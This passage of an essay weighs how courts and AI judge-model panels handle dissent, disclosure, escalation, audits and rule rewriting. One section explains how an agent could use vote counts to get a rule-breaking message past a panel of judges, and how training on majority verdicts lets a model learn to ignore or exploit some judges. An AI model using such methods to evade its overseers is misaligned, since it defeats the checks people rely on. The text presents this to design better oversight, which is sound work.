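Governments have more at stake than survey participants, and researchers can observe what governments do. Naurin and Stiansen studied whether governments complied with two human rights courts. They counted only dissents that favored the government, since a judge who wants a tougher order gives the government no excuse to resist.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights orders states to take steps such as paying compensation, prosecuting offenders or changing a law. States had fully complied with 55 percent of the 1,272 orders in the study. The predicted chance of full compliance was 24 percent if a judge had dissented from the order and 56 percent if the court was unanimous. These figures adjust for the type of order and for how strongly the state had resisted the case from the start. Without the adjustment there was no significant difference,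 because most split orders were about money, and states pay more readily than they change laws.

The gap at the European Court of Human Rights was smaller. Of 3,735 judgments there, 425 had at least one dissent in the state's favor. States took about five months longer to comply with these judgments. The median time for all judgments was 51 months. When three of seven judges dissented, the extra delay was about eight months.

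Opponents of a judgment quote its dissents. After the European court ruled against Britain's ban on prisoners voting, a member of the House of Lords pointed out that five of the 17 judges had dissented and called their opinions far more convincing than the majority's. An Italian high court has gone further, treating a well-argued dissent as one sign that Italian judges need not follow a European ruling.

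But controversial cases could produce both dissent and defiance without one causing the other. The Inter-American evidence is especially open to this objection. It contains only 80 split orders, from 11 judgments, and most of the dissents came from temporary judges the state had appointed for the case. A missing factor correlated at only 0.15 with both dissent and compliance would make the result insignificant. In Europe, leaving out the judge from the state concerned made the delay slightly longer, so national judges' loyalty to their own states doesn't explain it.

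Together, the studies suggest that a split decision does little harm with the general public, and may even help, but that a party that already wants to resist the ruling can quote the dissent. An AI developer has such parties too. If a panel blocks a product launch by three votes to two, the product team will read the two dissents closely. The developer should state in advance that a dissent doesn't suspend a verdict, even if it can lead to a review.

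### Minority views without names

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publishes the minority's reasons without naming its members. Under the board's June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a panel of five hears a standard case, and all five must vote. If they can't agree, the written decision includes the concurring or dissenting views. The whole board reviews the draft and can send the case to a new panel. Members may comment on a decision only through joint statements.

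The names of all board members are public, but the board doesn't reveal which five sat on a case, to keep them safe. Safety is a serious concern when a panel may have to rule on posts about an armed group or a violent government. Anonymity also makes it harder to pressure a member over a single vote.

Because the board's opinions are unsigned, nobody can follow a member's reasoning from one case to the next, as Jefferson wanted Congress to do with judges. After the board's 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, a law professor complained in The Volokh Conspiracy that "we have no idea who wrote this opinion."

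Diritti Comparati's *The Facebook Oversight Board* points out another gap. In its early cases, the board referred to "a minority" without saying whether that meant one member or two. One changed vote would reverse a three-to-two decision but not a four-to-one decision, and a four-to-one decision is usually more likely to be right. Leaving out the vote count can't be justified on safety grounds, because the count identifies nobody. An AI panel modeled on the board should report the count.

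### Who should see an AI panel's dissents

The right amount of disclosure depends on what each reader will do with it.

| Reader | Vote count | Reasons | Who voted which way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the panel | Yes | Yes | Models by name, people by a fixed code |
| Auditors and regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People affected by a decision | Yes, once it is final | Yes, without other people's data | No |
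| The public | Totals by type of case | Disagreements about the rules | No |
| The model under review | No | What to fix | No |

The EU court's reason for secrecy doesn't apply to judge models. The court hides votes from the governments that decide whether to reappoint its judges. On an AI panel, the developer decides which judge models stay, and it sees every vote. Hiding the votes from everyone else doesn't protect a dissenting model, and it makes it easier for the developer to replace that model unnoticed. An auditor who sees the individual votes and a dated list of changes to the panel can check whether the developer keeps removing models that dissent.

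Human overseers do need protection, particularly if they work for the developer. If each overseer is identified by a fixed code instead of a name, the staff who run the panel can track that overseer's accuracy, but only the auditor can match codes to people. The auditor should also choose which files to inspect, since a company that picks its own examples will probably pick ones that make it look good.

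Suppose an online marketplace uses three judge models to review listings, and they vote two to one to remove a seller's listing. The seller needs the decisive reason to correct the listing, and the dissent may contain the best argument for an appeal. The seller can also use the vote count to judge how much to trust the verdict, because split verdicts tend to be wrong more often than unanimous ones, as they were on Kohli's panel.

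A developer would therefore be wrong to aim for the effect Bentsen found. If users saw a split as a sign of fairness and accepted the verdict more readily, they would put more trust in the verdicts most likely to be wrong. A court that has to settle a dispute can reasonably want the losing side to accept the result, but a marketplace should want sellers to accept correct removals and appeal mistaken ones.

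All the studies above concern human judges, and experiments on how people react when told that AI judges disagreed seem rare. A developer could adapt Bentsen's design by telling some users nothing about the vote, some the count, and some the count and the dissenter's reason. The experiment should use cases with known answers and record whether users appeal wrong verdicts more often than right ones, not only whether they find the verdicts acceptable.

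### What the model can learn from a split

A model trying to get past a panel has the most to gain from knowing how the panel's votes split. Suppose an agent needs two of three judge models to approve a message that breaks the rules. One judge will always reject it. Another will approve it if it has the right opening, and the third if it has the right closing. Each new attempt at either part has a 1 in 20 chance of working.

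If the agent learns only whether the message passed, it has to get both parts right at once, which takes 400 attempts on average (20 × 20). If it also learns the vote count, it can rewrite the opening until the count improves, then do the same with the closing. Each part takes 20 attempts on average, so the total falls to 40, even though the agent never learns which judge changed its vote.

The agent should therefore get an instruction such as "remove the production forecast", without the count. The same reasoning applies to a user who can keep resubmitting a listing, so the table gives users the count only once a decision is final. Withholding the count isn't enough if the agent can make thousands of attempts, so the developer also needs to limit retries and have a person look at an agent that keeps rewording a blocked message.

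Training is different, because a model can learn how the panel splits from the rewards alone. Suppose only one of three judges notices invented citations. If the reward depends on the majority verdict, an answer with invented citations earns the full reward if the other two judges approve. After thousands of examples, the model may learn that it can ignore the third judge's objection. If the reward is instead the share of judges who approve, inventing citations lowers it by a third, so letting the dissent affect the reward gives the model a reason not to invent them.

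A model rewarded by vote share still gains from each judge it fools. To detect this, a developer can keep one or two judges out of training and use them only for checks. If approval from the training judges rises from 70 to 90 percent while approval from the held-out judges falls, the model has probably learned the training judges' weaknesses.

Publication can undo these precautions, because developers train models on public text. A dissent arguing that the policy on home addresses is too strict gives little help to a model trying to evade that policy, and the public has a good claim to read it. But if a dissent explains that the other two judges overlook confidential data in image captions, it shows a model how to get such data past them. Auditors should see that dissent immediately, but the public version can wait until the developer has fixed the weakness. The delay needs a deadline, because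 otherwise a developer could withhold anything embarrassing by calling it an unfixed weakness.

### Whether a court's authority carries over

People accept rulings they dislike partly because they already trust the court. Among Norwegians who opposed the asylum ruling, acceptance was almost 50 percent higher for those with the highest regard for the Supreme Court than for those with the lowest. That trust existed before anyone in the experiment read about a vote. People have no comparable trust in a new AI panel, and publishing dissents won't create it quickly.

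Judges also hold public office. The law determines how they are selected, what they may decide and how they can be removed, and they have a duty to apply rules they didn't choose. A judge model has no office to lose and can't answer for its decisions. The company that runs it can, but only if a law, contract or regulator requires it to.

Even for courts, procedure alone doesn't guarantee acceptance. The Supreme Court still publishes signed opinions and dissents, yet Davis and Hitt show that the two parties' supporters have come to see it very differently.

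The Oversight Board has secured more independence than most private bodies. Meta can't take back the money it has given the trust that funds the board. The board can remove a member only for breaking its code of conduct, by a two-thirds vote and with the approval of the trust's representatives. Even so, its decisions bind Meta because Meta agreed to be bound. Most AI panels are less independent of the company whose systems they judge.

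An AI panel can still earn more limited trust if its operator publishes its error rates and lets outsiders test them. When a public agency uses such a panel, the official who acts on the verdict should remain legally responsible for it. A private company can at least avoid using a court's vocabulary. A notice to the marketplace seller should state that two of three automated reviewers objected to the listing, name the company responsible, and explain how to reach a person who can restore the listing.

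## Using dissent to trigger review and revise the rules

A dissent doesn't change the result of its own case. Someone with more authority than the panel has to take up the objection, which can happen in several ways.

Rehearing by the full court is usually the fastest form of review, and one judge can start the process. According to *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2022), a draft from the federal judiciary's rules committees, a court doesn't have to vote on rehearing unless a judge calls for a vote. A majority must then agree to rehear the case. The Supreme Court's rule of four similarly lets fewer justices take up a case than are needed to decide it.

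The other routes are slower. When federal appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court can settle the question, but the split over *Freeman* lasted seven years before *Hughes* ended it. Congress can amend a statute, as it did two years after Ginsburg's dissent in Lilly Ledbetter's case. The Supreme Court can also abandon its own earlier decision, but *Apodaca* allowed convictions by non-unanimous juries for 48 years before the Court overruled it.

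### Whether a dissent gets a case reviewed

In Epstein and colleagues' data, appeals decisions with a dissent had a 9.0 percent chance of Supreme Court review, compared with 1.7 percent for those without one. The dissent may not cause all of that difference, because a hard case is likely to attract both a dissent and the Court's interest. The figures also don't show how often the Court then agreed with the dissenter.

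Even so, unanimous decisions probably supply most of the cases that the Court reviews. At those rates, if about 78 of 1,000 published appeals decisions had a dissent, the Court would take about 7 of the split decisions and 16 of the unanimous ones. The Court can review unanimous decisions because the losing side may ask for review whether or not a judge dissented.

An AI panel's decision often has no losing side to appeal it. If three judge models approve an email that leaks a production forecast, the agent has no reason to appeal, and the company doesn't know there is anything to appeal. A developer who copies only the part of the appellate system that responds to dissent will miss these unanimous mistakes.

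### Escalation with a guarantee

Escalation means sending a case to a larger, more expert or human panel. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a version with a statistical guarantee. A cheap judge model compares two answers, and its verdict stands if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold and then, if necessary, to a third. If the third model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide.

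The developer chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α. The method then looks for a confidence threshold λ that satisfies

chance that the judge agrees with people, when its confidence is at least λ ≥ 1 − α

To find λ, the developer needs a few hundred cases that people have already labeled. The search starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, software counts the judge's errors among the cases that clear the threshold and calculates a plausible upper limit on the true error rate. The search stops before that limit exceeds α.

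Suppose α is 15 percent and 200 cases clear the threshold. If the judge is wrong on 20 of them, the observed error rate is 10 percent and its upper limit at 90 percent confidence is about 13.3 percent, so the threshold passes. If the judge is wrong on 24, the observed rate is 12 percent but the upper limit is about 15.5 percent, so the threshold fails.

This margin mattered when Jung and colleagues tested the method on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They set a target of 85 percent agreement and repeated the test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data. The full method met the target in 91 percent of runs, compared with 54 percent for GPT-4 with a threshold that merely looked good enough on the calibration cases.

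Jung and colleagues also needed a better measure of confidence, because the judges' own probabilities were much too high. They asked a judge for a verdict up to five times, each time showing it a different set of examples of earlier human choices. Each set stood for a different person, and the more these simulated people agreed, the higher the confidence.

The system reached a verdict on 63.2 percent of the Chatbot Arena cases, which would leave people to decide 368 out of every 1,000. It agreed with people on 85.8 percent of the cases it decided, so people would still reject about 90 of those 632 verdicts. The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a group, not each individual verdict.

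The cases without a verdict were also harder for people. On average, 81.5 percent of human raters chose the more popular answer in those cases, compared with 90.2 percent in the rest. Some escalated cases may therefore have no clear answer for a human reviewer to find.

The models in this experiment are old, but the method works with any judge as long as the calibration cases resemble the later ones. Jung and colleagues relaxed this condition by calibrating on answers from some AI systems and testing on answers from others, and the target still held in more than 90 percent of runs. The later cases would differ much more from the calibration cases if they came from an agent that had learned to get past its overseers.

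### What a confidence threshold lets through

Later work has kept the basic design and tried to fix its weaknesses. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator, which met the agreement targets more reliably than the simulated people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain judge look for evidence before it abstains. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only if errors become rarer as confidence rises. That condition can fail when a judge chooses among more than two answers, so the method first narrows them to a short list.

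Escalation thresholds don't catch mistakes that a judge makes with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that GPT-6, acting as a judge, made 41 percent of its errors on RewardBench and 25 percent on JudgeBench with at least 90 percent confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53 and 68 percent.

A second language model may not catch a judge model's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 confident errors by a cheaper kind of judge model and gave the same items to three language models. The three models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 if their mistakes had been independent. Human raters were unanimous on only 17 of the 84 items, so some of the supposed errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear criterion. For the actual errors, a developer would do better to escalate to a person, or to a check against documents, than to another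 model.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested such a check on panels of three small models that judged short factual claims. They made half of the claims false by changing a number. In some versions of the test, the same three models could look at a trusted reference before deciding again.

| Claims checked against a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Checks per 300 claims |
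|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which the judges split | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| A random selection | 21.2% | 79.2% | 151 |
| Those that the majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 300 |

Checking the claims on which the three judges split halved the share of false claims that got through, but all three judges had accepted every false claim that remained. Checking claims at random did about as well. Checking every claim the majority accepted stopped all the false claims with almost the same number of checks, but it left many true claims rejected.

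The perfect scores in the table depend on references that directly contradict the false claims. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search engine to supply references for scientific claims, acceptance of false claims fell from 21.1 to about 2 percent, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5 to roughly 30 percent. A panel of larger judge models (27 to 72 billion parameters) had the same weakness, accepting 44 of 190 false scientific claims, 21 of them unanimously.

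### A review budget for 1,000 cases

Suppose three judge models decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a company can pay people to review 200 of them. As in the earlier model of shared mistakes, each judge is right 80 percent of the time, and all three give the same answer in 39 percent of cases and vote independently in the rest. Assume the human reviewers are always right.

The panel would split on about 293 cases and be wrong on 59 of those, or 20 percent. It would be unanimous on 707 and wrong on 83 of those, or 12 percent. Reviewing a split case is therefore more likely to turn up a mistake, but more than half of the mistakes are in the unanimous cases.

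| Splits reviewed | Unanimous cases reviewed | Errors found in splits | Errors found in unanimous cases | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 150 | 50 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 12 | 32 |

Reviewing only split votes finds the most errors, but it doesn't show the company how often the judges are unanimously wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 89 percent of the time would also split on about 293 cases in 1,000, but would make only one unanimous error. The company couldn't tell from the votes whether it had that panel or the one with 83 unanimous errors.

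Moving 50 reviews to randomly chosen unanimous cases means the reviewers find about four fewer errors, but it lets us estimate how often unanimous decisions are wrong. Six errors in 50 audits suggest a rate of 12 percent, with a plausible range of about 5 to 24 percent. Even at the low end, more than 30 unanimous decisions would be wrong. That is enough to rule out a panel whose judges err independently, and a strong reason to change the judges or buy more reviews.

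The company can also use the audits to estimate the panel's overall error rate, if it sets each case's chance of review in advance and selects cases at random. Each error found in the 50 audited unanimous cases represents about 14 errors among all 707 (707 / 50), so six errors imply about 85. Each error found in 150 randomly chosen split cases represents about two errors among all the splits. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits as the default wherever there is money for them. An estimate based on known audit chances is right on average, even if the evaluator's model of the judges' mistakes is wrong.

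Once some audits are random, the company can aim others at suspicious cases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives each verdict a risk score without human labels. The score rises if the panel's overall preference is weak, if a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses would predict, or if the verdict changes when the answers swap places or the rubric is reworded. In one case, 17 judges agreed on the wrong answer, but their preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

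Across five benchmarks, panels were wrong on about 27 percent of all cases, but on only 14.7 percent of cases in the half with the lowest risk scores. In the half with the lowest uncertainty by the best simpler measure, they were wrong on 17.4 percent. Ba and colleagues also found that when at least 80 percent of the judges agreed, their score separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the alternatives did. The score can still miss a mistake that every judge makes confidently and consistently, so it doesn't replace the random audits.

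### When to overturn the majority

Human review is expensive, so a developer may want software to decide whether a dissenter was right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tried this with three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The models answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, first alone and then after two rounds of debate.

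They split two to one on 686 questions (39.1 percent), and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5 percent). In this experiment, a dissent was therefore a good reason to review an answer but a poor reason to reverse it, since always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19 points.

He, Qiao and colleagues trained a small classifier, built from decision trees, to pick out the exceptions. It used 22 facts about each debate, such as whether the minority held its position, whether it brought new arguments, and how often the other models endorsed its reasoning. GPT-4o supplied eight of the 22 by grading the arguments. Each correct reversal gains one answer and each wrong one loses one, so

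change in accuracy = (correct reversals − wrong reversals) / all questions

| Who decides on reversals | Correct | Wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o, after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| A perfect judge of the two sides | 175 | 0 | +9.98 points |

GPT-4o sided with a correct minority more often than the classifier did, but it also overturned many more correct majorities. He, Qiao and colleagues attribute these errors to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. It may also have overturned majorities too readily because no threshold limited it, and a newer model could do better.

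The classifier's reported gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He, Qiao and colleagues chose each benchmark's threshold using the same questions on which they reported the result. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. The gain also varied a lot by subject. On grade-school mathematics, where a minority can point to an arithmetic error, the classifier made 11 reversals, all correct. On common-sense questions, it made five, two of them wrong.

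Even perfect reversals would have left accuracy at 84.3 percent. The majority was wrong on about 450 questions, and a minority could have corrected 175 of them. Nearly all of the remaining 275 or so errors came from cases where the models agreed, according to He, Qiao and colleagues' counts.

For a panel of overseers, the classifier's score may be more useful for ranking splits for review than for overturning the majority's decisions. People who can review only 150 of the 293 splits could start with those in which the minority seems most likely to be right. They would also need to review a few of the others, chosen at random, so that they can still estimate the error rate.

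### Rewriting a rule that overseers read differently

Sometimes a panel splits because the rule is unclear. Reviewing such cases one at a time is wasteful if a clearer rule would settle them all, which is why legislatures amend statutes and agencies issue detailed regulations.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested an automated version of this. (Gur-Arieh and colleagues disputed their reading of disagreement as inconsistency.) They turned Anthropic's published principles into 56 rules and asked five models whether real chatbot conversations complied. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Telling all five models to interpret a rule in the same way, for example narrowly or according to its purpose, usually reduced the disagreement.

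They then tried changing the rules. One model judged each conversation 12 times, each time with a different interpretive strategy adapted from those that courts use. The measure of disagreement was entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of interpreters who answer yes. It is 1 for a six-to-six split, about 0.41 for eleven to one, and 0 if all twelve agree. A second model proposed new wordings for the five most disputed rules, and software kept the versions that produced the least disagreement. He, Nadeem and colleagues tested the results on 5,000 other conversations.

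| Original rule for a response | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights | Not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

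The new rule on torture requires less than the original, although most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. A response that explains how to bake bread clearly complies with the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture, but a literal reader could say it breaks the original rule because it fails to "discourage and oppose" torture. This difference probably explains much of the improvement. However, a response that stays neutral when a user defends torture could now pass too, which whoever wrote the original rule may not have wanted.

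Consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended, as He, Nadeem and colleagues accept. All 12 interpreters were also the same model with different instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether different models, or people, would agree on the new wording.

### More agreement, but no closer to people

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, directly compared the judges with people. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before collecting results. Five judge models from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues using existing rubrics. An editor model split each rubric into smaller clauses, found those the judges disagreed on most, and rewrote them without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses chosen at random.

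On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the random clauses had almost no effect, so the disputed clauses were a source of disagreement. But the judges' agreement with experts changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

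If a clause has two readings, the judges' votes can show that it is unclear, but they can't show which reading the experts had in mind. The editor has to pick one, and the judges then all follow it. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have made the editor's wording especially easy for those judges to agree on. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human ratings or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

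A rubric can also improve without raising agreement among judges. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) rewrote criteria to stop responses that violate the rubric's intent from earning high scores. The success rate of attempts to exploit the rubric this way fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent. Agreement among the judges also fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have rejected the better rubric.

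### Resolving a disagreement or suppressing it

A new rule resolves a disagreement if it brings the panel's verdicts closer to the right answer, or to what the people responsible for the rule have decided it should mean. It suppresses the disagreement if the overseers start giving the same answer without getting closer to either. The votes can look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer needs cases with answers from outside the panel.

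Suppose a developer sets aside 100 cases on which the panel split, has the policy's owners decide them, and hides those decisions from whoever rewrites the rule. Under the old rule, the panel's majority agrees with the owners on 60 cases. Under the new rule, the panel is unanimous on 85. If the majority now agrees with the owners on 78, the rewrite has resolved a good part of the disagreement.

If it still matches them on 60, the rewrite has made the panel worse, even though its accuracy is unchanged. All 100 cases used to go to human review because the judges split. Now only 15 do, so at least 25 of the 40 wrong verdicts take effect without anyone looking at them.

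The test set should also include unanimous cases to check that the new wording hasn't broken something that worked. A control like Han and Kim's, which rewrites unrelated clauses, shows whether any edit would have had the same effect.

The owners should answer separately, and the developer should keep every answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when human raters disagree, comparing judge models with a single pooled label often makes the models appear to match or surpass people. If the owners split six to four on a case, a unanimous panel of judge models is no improvement. The owners need to decide what they want before anyone rewrites the rule.

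Replacing a judge can suppress disagreement too. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a panel that required all three judges to approve each test question. Two judges approved 99 and 92 percent of the questions, and the third approved 36 percent. Dropping the third would have left a panel that rarely disagreed because both judges approved nearly everything. The benchmark's developers instead tested ten candidate judges on questions with deliberate defects, such as a wrong answer key, and replaced the panel based on the results.

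Past dissents that turned out to be right are good material for such tests. Suppose someone reads the rest of the supplier agreement and confirms that the second overseer was right about the forecast. The company drafts a policy line stating that forecasts for unannounced products are confidential. Before the company adopts it, the developer can run a few hundred old emails through the panel under both versions of the policy, see which verdicts change, and ask the policy's owners whether those changes are correct. The developer adds the supplier email to the permanent test set to catch any later change of judge or wording that undoes the correction. If the agent was trained on earlier verdicts, the developer also has to relabel the affected ones, or the agent will keep learning the old rule.
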